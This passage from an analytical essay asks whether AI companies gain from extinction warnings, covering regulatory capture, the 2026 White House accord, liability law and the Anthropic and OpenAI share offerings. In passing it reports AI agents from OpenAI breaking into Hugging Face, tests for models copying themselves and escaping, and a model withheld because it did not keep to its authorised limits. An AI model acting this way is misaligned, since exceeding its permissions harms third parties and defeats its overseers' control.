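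Johnson was plainly deferring to the industry, but extinction warnings may have had little to do with it, because he was already willing to leave the companies alone. In 2025 the House under his leadership passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1.

Journalists defer to AI insiders too. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complained that few reporters had questioned Coxon's and Hubinger's claims, because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He quoted Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", with journalists treating insiders with awe and labelling critics "sceptics". Hubinger studies how to control AI systems, so reporters had reason to listen to him, but training a model doesn't teach anyone how to write a statute or run an inspectorate.

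The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries more about how such talk affects the public. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) described talk of superhuman AI as a dangerous ideology, whether it excites or terrifies people. According to The Herald, she says that technology companies constantly tell people AI "will determine our future". Anyone who believes that will feel powerless and see little point in voting or campaigning about it. The warnings of September 2026, however, seem to have had partly the opposite effect. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, an essay hostile to extinction talk, concedes that the alarm led more lawmakers to discuss regulation seriously and prompted new action from states and cities.

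### What the companies are supposed to gain

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, tried to reconcile the AI safety and AI ethics camps, and listed the ways in which companies gain from talk of existential risk. It makes their technology look powerful, which helps with publicity, recruitment and investment. It also affects regulation:

- executives dominate the conversation about rules, with the message that "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you"
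- companies appear to call for regulation while avoiding it for "lesser" technologies that couldn't end the world
- companies put off awkward legal questions about copyright and surveillance
- red tape hampers their competitors

Bristow and colleagues collected these charges without testing them. Their sources are largely journalism, opinion pieces and blog posts, and they withheld some references because the subject was sensitive. They state as fact that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, but elsewhere in the paper they list this as a point of disagreement. Some of the claimed benefits also conflict. A company can gain from heavy regulation or from escaping regulation, but a critic has to say in advance which one the warnings are meant to produce.

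Bristow and colleagues note that academics and campaigners with nothing to sell may unintentionally promote corporate interests. They also report that some AI ethics critics would like safety researchers simply to admit that extinction warnings benefit companies, whether or not the danger is real.

The AI Now Institute's report *Artificial Power* extends the charge to promises about AI as well as threats. It argues that companies use grand stories about AGI "to quell any form of interrogation and critique". An objection to one hiring program can seem petty if AGI is about to change everything.

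### The reverse of the tobacco strategy

Companies under threat of regulation usually play down the danger of their products. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, starts with a meeting of American cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, after scientists had linked smoking to disease. The executives decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became their mantra. Other industries copied them. Even nuclear power companies, which really could cause a catastrophe, always minimised the risk.

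He argues that AI executives do the reverse by drawing attention to dangers that haven't happened yet. This makes present harms look small and lets the executives claim that only they can control what they have made. The older method is still in use. In a March 2026 trial over whether social media is addictive, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against the companies' products was too weak.

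Kayser-Bril supports his theory with a change in official language. He writes that American documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021 never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. He adds that within months she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

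This history is too simple. In October 2016, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* mentioned the fear that superintelligent machines might leave humans extinct, but concluded that it should have little influence on current policy. Officials were treating the idea differently by 2023, but ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime and may help explain the change. European negotiators also kept the AI Act's high-risk rules in December 2023, despite the warnings.

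Historians know how tobacco executives planned their campaign because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. No such documents have yet shown AI executives planning to use extinction warnings as a diversion, and Kayser-Bril himself thinks opportunism is more likely than a secret meeting. Few industries face tighter rules than nuclear power, which supports Swoboda and colleagues' point that frightened voters want more regulation.

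### Altman's licences

Sam Altman made the first prominent proposal of this kind to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. He suggested a new federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke their licences. The agency would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend qualified people.

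Kennedy's question illustrates the indispensability claim, since a senator was asking OpenAI's chief executive to help choose the company's regulator. But the licensing proposal would have let the government forbid OpenAI's main product. The Nation argued that the licences would protect incumbents, a charge that libertarians also make.

The journalist Karen Hao, who has written a book about OpenAI, told Democracy Now! that the hearing worked as a diversion. She said the senators asked about jobs, copyright and the environment, Altman told them to worry about rogue AI escaping from data centres, and they turned from current regulation to future regulation. She exaggerates somewhat, since Altman also discussed jobs and copyright that day and called the use of AI to manipulate voters one of his greatest concerns.

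By her account, once Trump was back in office, Altman returned to the Senate to ask for a "light-touch approach", arguing that America would otherwise lose to China and that fifty different sets of state rules would cost too much to follow. He has kept to that position. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), he told Politico in October 2026 that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits. Altman's warnings had won him senators' attention but produced no law, and Congress never created the licensing agency.

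In September 2023 more than 60 senators attended a closed forum on AI, to which the organisers had invited mostly technology executives and only a few researchers and campaigners. One of the researchers, Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, described it in MIT Technology Review's *An inside look at Congress’s first AI regulation forum* (2023). She thought the organisers had invited famous executives because senators would turn up to see them. Afterwards she noticed senators repeating the executives' claims to the press, such as promises that AI would solve hunger and cancer. Wealth and fame can evidently make politicians defer to a company without any warnings of extinction.

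### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after three weeks of headlines about extinction, Trump announced voluntary safety standards for AI. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the people beside him included Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

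The table compares it with Altman's proposed licences, Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside the companies, and Gebru's preference for holding companies liable under existing law.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licences (2023 proposal) | A federal agency | The agency and independent auditors | The agency, by withdrawing a licence |
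| White House accord | The companies and the president | Company staff, a board committee and an external auditor | Nobody, under the accord itself |
| Embedded evaluators | Each company and its evaluators | The evaluators | Nobody |
| Existing law | Legislatures and courts | Plaintiffs' lawyers, state attorneys general and federal agencies | Courts and agencies |

Trump called the accord morally binding and said it would involve "tremendous self-policing". In WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, agreed with her interviewer that the arrangement was like a fox guarding a henhouse. She called the commitments "laughably toothless" compared with the dangers the companies themselves describe.

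The external auditor looks like the strongest part of the accord, but much depends on who chooses and pays it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's books for years while earning large fees from the company, which collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies, but no such board oversees auditors working under the accord.

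The promises may still have some legal force. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so the Federal Trade Commission could bring a case against a company that advertises its compliance with the accord and then ignores it. The commission has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers. Khan doubts it will be tough on chief executives who have private lunches with the president.

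The accord fits the indispensability claim well because it leaves nearly everything to the companies. It is harder to say whether it weakened regulation. Two weeks earlier, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, so without the warnings there might have been no accord. The accord would have done harm if legislators who were ready to pass a law decided it was no longer needed. *The Contrarian* mentions a bipartisan AI safety bill that had stalled, and the reasons the bill's supporters give for dropping or pursuing it would be useful evidence.

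### What only the companies know

The best defence of these arrangements is that the companies know things that regulators don't. They have the unreleased models, the training records and the logs of what their agents did, and they employ many of the people who can interpret them. A regulator who refused to deal with the companies would have to wait for a product's release to examine it, but the attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

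This dependence arises in industries where nobody talks about extinction. America's Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees certify much of the 737 MAX, because they knew the aircraft best and the agency lacked the staff. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei has called for binding regulation modelled on this agency. The agency is a sensible model overall, since flying is extremely safe, but the MAX case shows that a regulator with full legal powers can still rely too heavily on a manufacturer.

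Embedded evaluators are meant to reduce the companies' advantage. Altman has pledged that OpenAI will match Anthropic's promise to admit them, the news agency ANI reported in September 2026. Outsiders can learn a lot this way. In August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, which nobody could have established without OpenAI's records.

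Evaluators of this kind show that people outside a company can judge its systems once they have access, which weakens part of the claim that the leading firms are indispensable. But the company decides whether to grant that access, which supports another part of the claim and gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a more formal version. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that he proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, and that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive praised the idea. The comparison makes the accord look stronger than it is, because the financial body can fine or expel brokers and is supervised by a government agency.

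A legislature can make outside checks compulsory, as Illinois has done with SB 315, which requires frontier companies to undergo outside audits. The companies may still know more than the auditor, but refusing an audit would violate the law rather than just a voluntary commitment.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, are more ambiguous. Gizmodo called them "AI Industry-Approved" in its headline about the signing. Both bills began in 2025 as attempts to organise private checks on AI. AB 1405 would have had AI auditors enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors for misconduct. The first version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and given the developers of certified systems a defence against lawsuits for injury or damage. Companies could have used certification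 to protect themselves from the kind of lawsuits that Gebru relies on. Critics of the laws should therefore examine how a certificate affects lawsuits against a company, which matters far more than whether the industry approved.

A company may support a rule because it thinks the rule is right, fears a worse one, wants to bind less careful competitors, or expects the proposal to fail. Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that put American tobacco under federal regulation, while its smaller rivals opposed it and called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law probably did help the market leader, but it also banned most flavoured cigarettes and let the government regulate what goes into the rest. We can't tell whom a bill serves from a company's support alone, though that support is a reason to read the bill closely.

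### Liability under existing law

Gebru accuses the companies of trying to escape liability under existing law, and she thinks the search for new arrangements is part of the problem. "What is actually happening is regulatory capture," she told Democracy Now!

Her argument depends on how people describe an accident. A manufacturer is responsible when its defective product hurts someone, but it can seem like another victim if the harm is attributed to a rogue intelligence. *The Contrarian* borrows a phrase from the writer Dan Davies and calls superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability sink", something that absorbs the blame so that no person has to take it. In a remark quoted by the Los Angeles Times, the law professor Zephyr Teachout complained that many people treat the matter as settled because OpenAI says it didn't intend the break-ins.

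Extinction warnings don't make the leading firms indispensable to enforcing much of the law. Khan's *Slippery slop* describes three kinds of law that apply to AI companies. Product liability covers defective or dangerous goods. Tort law requires companies not to act negligently or recklessly, and a company can be negligent without meaning any harm. Consumer protection law can apply when a business injures people by failing to take adequate precautions. Several judges have allowed such cases against AI companies to go ahead. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed.

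Lawsuits can also expose information that companies keep secret. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its executives testify, whether or not they expect disclosure to help their reputation. The tobacco papers came out this way. Khan notes that juries have more recently heard how Meta concealed evidence that its products harmed children.

But liability works slowly and only after harm is done. It also requires victims to know what happened, and someone whose job application was rejected by a program may never find that out. Criminal hacking law usually requires intent, which is hard to show when AI agents attack a target nobody told them to attack. Liability fails altogether for the largest dangers. Nobody could sue after an extinction, and even in a smaller disaster a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to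 prevent a disaster that would cost more than that.

Ramzanali and Lenhart add that laws written for other industries leave large gaps. They compare the American government's reliance on these laws to "technical debt", the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline that make later changes harder. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety testing and transparency, protect data and encourage competition. Khan doesn't think existing law is enough either. She calls for mandatory tests of advanced systems, independent supervision and the break-up of the largest AI companies. Gebru's alternative is therefore a good answer to the idea that no laws apply to AI companies, but it can't replace inspecting dangerous systems before they are used.

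Khan is less fair to Amodei. She summarises his plan as letting the companies police themselves while the government exempts them from antitrust law and talks to China, and she leaves out the legislation he outlined in the sequel to his essay. A reader can object to companies negotiating limits among themselves and still acknowledge the rest of his plan.

### Evidence that would establish capture

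Gebru calls the outcome regulatory capture, but the presence of executives at policy meetings isn't enough to prove it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set out a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). An accuser should first say what the public interest requires, so that others can dispute it, and then show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry sought the change and plausibly caused much of it. To blame extinction warnings in particular, a critic would also need signs that the warnings persuaded officials, and that ordinary lobbying and campaign donations would not have produced the same result.

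By this test, the case against the accord is incomplete. The accord replaced no federal statute on frontier models, so it is hard to say what it weakened. The case would become strong if Congress used the accord as a reason to overrule state laws such as Illinois's, or to protect the signers from lawsuits. Drafts of the accord would also help, especially if they showed that companies removed penalties officials had wanted. If a regulator blocked a profitable release over a company's objections, that would be good evidence against capture.

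Regulators have already come close to depending on the leading firms. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials acted without waiting for the companies to write the rules, but they lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. According to Fakti.bg, Gebru has warned that treating AI purely as a matter of national security can take decisions about it out of public debate. Records of the negotiations would show whether officials tested the companies' assurances or took their word.

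## Who in the industry gives these warnings, and do they gain by it?

Most of the people who run Big Tech companies have never warned that AI could cause human extinction, though critics often name those companies as the beneficiaries of such warnings. The journalist Garrison Lovely collected their public statements in December 2024 for *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay in his newsletter, Obsolete. He reasoned that if talk of extinction served the largest technology companies, their chief executives would be among the first to take it up.

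### What the executives have said

When Lovely wrote, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could lead to human extinction. Musk's AI company, xAI, has since merged with SpaceX. Lovely found that the rest of the industry mostly offered reassurance or said nothing.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Four months earlier, though, in an interview that a reader quoted under Lovely's essay, he said that runaway AI would be a real problem if it happened, so companies should start with uses where people are unquestionably in charge. Some of his senior colleagues go further. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the extinction statement of 2023, as did Mustafa Suleyman, then head of a start-up, whom Microsoft hired the following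 year. In December 2025 Suleyman said that Microsoft would stop developing any system that threatened to escape its control.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has been more consistently dismissive. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". In April 2024 he said that nothing he expected anyone to work on in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. His language had changed a little by July 2025, when he announced that Meta was pursuing superintelligence and conceded that it would raise new safety concerns. A year later Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' letter on pacing AI.

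Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018 and said in 2023 that AI was more likely to save people than destroy them. His successor, Andy Jassy, praised the benefits of AI in a 2024 letter to shareholders that didn't mention extinction. When a television interviewer asked Tim Cook, then head of Apple, about extinction, he called for regulation but avoided the question.

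Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, and its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a *New Yorker* writer in 2023 that AI works no differently from a microwave oven and that he had never worried about it. In January 2026 he complained on a podcast that "doomer" stories had done a lot of damage and were scaring people away from investing, which suggests he doesn't think extinction warnings help sell chips.

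Alphabet belongs in both groups because it owns Google DeepMind. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2023 that humanity might lose control of AI. In 2025 he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", though he expected people to work together to prevent the worst.

Lovely's most telling evidence is a private conversation. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. Zuckerberg had no public audience to impress, and he evidently thought talk of extinction was bad for his company.

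Lovely also noticed that the leaders of the labs had become more cheerful as their companies grew. In 2015 Altman said that AI would most likely end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". By November 2023 he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and his long post of September 2024 didn't mention extinction. A month later Amodei published an essay on how wonderful a world with AI could be. Lovely attributed the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, and thought that companies no longer needed fear to attract money or engineers. That part of his account is now out of date, since Amodei spent September 2026 arguing for a slower pace and Altman agreed with him, but the contrast between the labs and most of Big Tech has held up better.

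### Owners, landlords and resellers

Critics answer that a company can profit from warnings it leaves others to make. Another reader replied to Lovely with a passage from a 2023 paper by Whittaker, David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West, which describes Microsoft gaining from two lobbying positions that seem to conflict. Microsoft's code-sharing site, GitHub, argued that regulators should leave open-source AI alone. GitHub depends on open-source programmers for business and training data. OpenAI, which Microsoft had funded, argued that models above a certain threshold were too dangerous to release openly. That argument protected OpenAI from open competitors and made its models sound powerful. Nadella could benefit from it without making it himself.

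Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, according to the final prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share offering. At the offer price, the two stakes were worth about $260 billion more than Amazon and Google had paid for them. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also bought shares in a private sale alongside the offering.

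Amazon and Google also make money from Anthropic in other ways. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the online marketplaces of cloud companies, which keep a fee on each sale. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its total commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

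OpenAI has similar ties. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of it after a restructuring in October 2025. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, said in Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) that the company had also raised money from other large technology firms, sovereign wealth funds and mutual funds. OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025, so it needs a great deal of money.

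These ties support the critics' answer for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, regardless of what Huang tells reporters about the danger. The answer is weaker for Apple and Meta, which are not among the investors Lichtenberg lists. Meta competes with both labs and has given away many of its models, so public fear of powerful open models would hurt its strategy.

Amazon and Google can't use their shares in Anthropic to decide what it says about extinction, because those shares carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the voting power, and an independent trust can choose most of the directors. A supplier of computing power has other kinds of leverage, and Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that there are conflicts of interest that are hard to predict. Still, the critics' answer requires that the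 warnings made Anthropic more valuable, whether or not Amazon ordered them. A list of shareholders can't show that, since customers might have bought just as much from Anthropic if its founders had never mentioned extinction.

### The share offerings

In remarks published on 5 November, Gebru suggested to Duran that the labs talked up the danger to help their share offerings, then used the danger as an excuse to delay the offerings. Events since June 2026 allow a partial test of this suggestion.

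| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic and then OpenAI file confidentially for share offerings |
| 25 June | The *New York Times* reports that OpenAI is leaning towards waiting until 2027 |
| 5 September | Reuters reports that Anthropic will start marketing its shares in mid-October at the earliest |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 11 September | Altman rules out a 2026 listing for OpenAI |
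| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

Anthropic did not use safety as an excuse to stay private. When Gebru's interview appeared, potential investors doubted that the company would list that month, but two weeks later it raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (2026) shows that the company had put off marketing the shares before Coxon resigned, so the alarm over his warning can't explain that delay.

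Her argument is stronger for OpenAI. The company filed for an IPO on 8 June, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026), but was having second thoughts within three weeks. Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026) reports that a main consideration in June was SpaceX's offering, as its shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public — Is OpenAI Ready To Follow?* adds that OpenAI deferred its plan amid reports that its revenue had fallen behind Anthropic's. When Altman said in September that "everything happening with safety" made this a bad moment to go public, he gave a new reason for a delay that OpenAI had been considering since June.

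The new reason could still be genuine, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime. Altman argued that shareholders would pressure the company just as it had to decide how fast to proceed. But he left himself room to change his mind. Raj (2026), in *OpenAI won't go public until its AI models are safe*, quotes him saying it would be "kind of bad for the world" if OpenAI waited too long.

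Stephan (2026), in *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf*, relays a *Financial Times* report of 1 December that OpenAI, still a private company, was struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027. If three months of talk about dangerous models made private investors more willing to invest, the effect was too small to close the round.

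Anthropic's valuation gives some indication of whether the September warnings helped it. Shareholders were talking about $2 trillion in mid-August, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, and The Tech Portal reports that the same figure was still circulating in early October, after the most intense weeks of extinction talk. Expectations dropped to about $1.5 trillion later in October, after the company had shown investors some of its accounts, as Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports. Revenue growth had slowed from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third, which is enough to explain the fall. The valuations are rough figures that investors gave to reporters, though, so the warnings could have had a small effect in either direction without it showing.

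*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, well above the offer price of $83, and closed at just over $97. A day later they were down to $88.30, while the Nasdaq index fell by more than 5 per cent, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals*. Movements that large would outweigh any effect of what Amodei had written in September.

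### What warning costs

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, argued in September 2026 that the warnings make no sense as marketing. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," he wrote. He granted that customers might feel they can't do without a product powerful enough that it might kill everyone. But AI was already unpopular in the United States, and politicians had used the statements from Anthropic's researchers to call for hearings and pauses. The labs needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations, and a pause would stop that growth.

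Axios' *The AI twilight zone*, written the day after Coxon resigned, supports his account of the mood. It described the labs as "in full panic" about losing control of the politics. Coxon's warning had already drawn 142 million views on X. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for colleagues. Even Ted Cruz, who usually stresses the race with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the country needed guardrails. Few companies could buy that much publicity, but no marketing department would choose publicity of this kind. But the labs got a voluntary accord from the White House that month, so the calls for a federal pause have so far done them little harm.

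Opposition to data centres has hurt AI companies more. In the November elections, voters in many states backed measures to limit building them. AI shares fell for two days, and investors began to question the timing of Anthropic's offering and push for a lower price, according to the Reuters report *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026). It isn't clear how much extinction warnings influenced the vote, since people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bill without having a view on superintelligence. Axios notes that until September the backlash had centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and the data centres themselves.

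Labs also lose sales when they withhold products. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that OpenAI had abandoned plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful rivals. These disadvantages come more from caution than from warning about extinction, and a lab could do either without the other. Holding back a model is therefore better evidence that a company takes danger seriously than any number of essays. The prospectus is weaker evidence because a company that hides a risk from investors can expect to be sued, so its lawyers have reason to list every risk they can think of.

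Warnings can also create legal trouble. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. A chief executive who has published essays on how dangerous such models could become will find it hard to say he didn't know of the danger. Moran also mentions Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon earlier in the year over its refusal to drop restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Gebru had told Duran that a desire for defence contracts helped to explain the rhetoric, but Anthropic risked losing a large customer in this dispute.

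Kantrowitz expected the alarm to slow the momentum of both share offerings. OpenAI did postpone, partly for older reasons, but Anthropic went on to set a record. His argument is stronger against the idea that warnings benefit the whole industry than against the idea that they benefit one lab at the expense of others. Public fear of AI would hurt every company that needs a data centre, including Meta and Amazon, but a company known for worrying about safety may win nervous customers from its competitors. That could explain both Huang's irritation and Anthropic's willingness to keep giving warnings.

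Individuals can gain from these warnings even when their employers don't. Kantrowitz points out that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though he doesn't think this invalidates what they say.

### Do they mean it?

The accusation of cynicism is weakest against people who gave the same warnings before they had a company to promote. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Lovely suspects that the founders' statements from a decade ago are close to what they really think.

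Altman's case is less clear than Legg's. Three months after that post, he proposed to Musk, who was very rich and very worried about AI, that they start an AI project to get there before Google. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay was also posted, one reader thought Altman's record fitted a man who talked up extinction to win support and played it down once that served him better. The Obsolete Newsletter's author replied that he largely agreed that some people had exploited the fear, and he considered OpenAI to have gained the most from hype. But he guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015, the year after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out.

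People who give something up provide better evidence. Coxon said he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he didn't know it would when he refused. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). These pledges make personal greed a less likely motive, although the remaining fifth is still a fortune and large donations also bring influence.

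Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, said in a reply to Gebru that he had left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons and that he still ranked extinction as the greater danger. Critics accuse people who fear extinction of neglecting harms such as military misuse, but that accusation can't fairly be made against him, and he has no obvious reason to protect his former employer. His example is much weaker evidence about the motives of the executives who stayed.

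Sincerity on this scale is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are a trick, but the warnings may still be useful to the companies, because that depends on how listeners respond. An investor who hears a warning and decides that AI must be worth owning will make the same decision whether or not the speaker meant it. A sincere speaker may even be better for business, since a researcher who has given up his shares is more convincing than a press release.

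No one has to plan this, either. People who believe that AI could transform or end the world are unusually willing to devote their lives to building it, and investors can profit from their work without sharing their beliefs. The company only has to tolerate what its staff say. Evan Hubinger, for example, was still working at Anthropic when he publicly agreed with Coxon.

On the day Anthropic listed, it published a message from Amodei, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He named loss of control among the risks of AI and promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, whatever the business or political pressure. Some of the people who bought shares that day may have done so because of such warnings, while others may simply have looked at revenue, which had grown thirteenfold in a year.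 Amodei may have been sincere, but that wouldn't show how many people bought for each reason.

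## If the warnings serve the firms, does that count against their truth?

In November 2026 the Spanish newspaper El Español asked Emily Bender whether the apocalyptic warnings about AI were an economic strategy, and she said yes (*Emily Bender, experta en IA*, 2026). She repeated that doomers and boosters share a fantasy of all-powerful machines, and added that this fantasy encourages people to buy the technology as soon as possible. Her answer both explains why people issue the warnings and claims that the warnings are false. The explanation could be correct even if the machines were coming, so she needs other grounds for claiming that the warnings are false.

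### The genetic fallacy

Philosophers call judging a belief true or false merely by where it came from the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a poor source of chemistry, but experiments have shown that benzene does have a ring structure. Similarly, an arms manufacturer who profits from warning of an invasion may still be right.

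Much of the argument in September 2026 was about where the warnings came from. The subheading of Tenbarge's (2026) *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* refers to a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Tenbarge also repeated a report that Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years, doesn't believe the extinction warnings either, but he defended Coxon. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) complained of lies about Coxon's time at the company and of attempts to portray him as a Democratic operative. He counted about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic together. The length of Coxon's employment is relevant to whether he knows what his colleagues believe, but not to whether a superintelligence would kill anyone.

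A speaker's interest can still matter, because people often have to take the speaker's word. When Dario Amodei argues that AI will improve faster once it helps to build its successors, readers can examine his reasoning without caring who he is. When Evan Hubinger says that Anthropic isn't clearly on track to control a superintelligence, hardly anyone outside the company can check, so readers have to decide how far to trust him. Marx fairly questions whether the industry can be trusted to say where its technology is going. Even Price, who thinks institutions should filter out attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, makes an exception for attacks that bear on the credibility of their advice.

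### How much a self-interested warning is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how the companies' interest affects their credibility. Suppose someone thinks, before hearing from any company, that there is a 5 per cent chance that the risk from AI is serious. Of 1,000 possible worlds that fit what this person knows, the risk is serious in 50. The person then hears the companies warn of extinction, and can rule out every world in which the companies would have kept quiet.

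| How often the companies would warn | Serious worlds left | Other worlds left | Chance that the risk is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time, whether or not the risk is serious | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| 80% if it is serious, 40% if it isn't | 40 | 380 | about 9.5% |
| 40% if it is serious, 80% if it isn't | 20 | 760 | about 2.6% |

In the first row, the companies would issue the same warnings whether or not the risk was serious, perhaps because warnings attract investors, so a warning leaves the chance of serious risk at 5 per cent. In the next row, they would warn twice as often if the risk was serious, so a warning almost doubles that chance. Statisticians call this figure of two the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a warning is if it is true than if it is false.

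An independent witness who would give a warning in 60 per cent of the serious worlds and 20 per cent of the others has a likelihood ratio of three. If this witness also warns, the chance of a serious world rises from the 9.5 per cent in the middle row to 24 per cent. If the companies' warnings had been worthless, the same witness would have raised it from 5 per cent to about 14.

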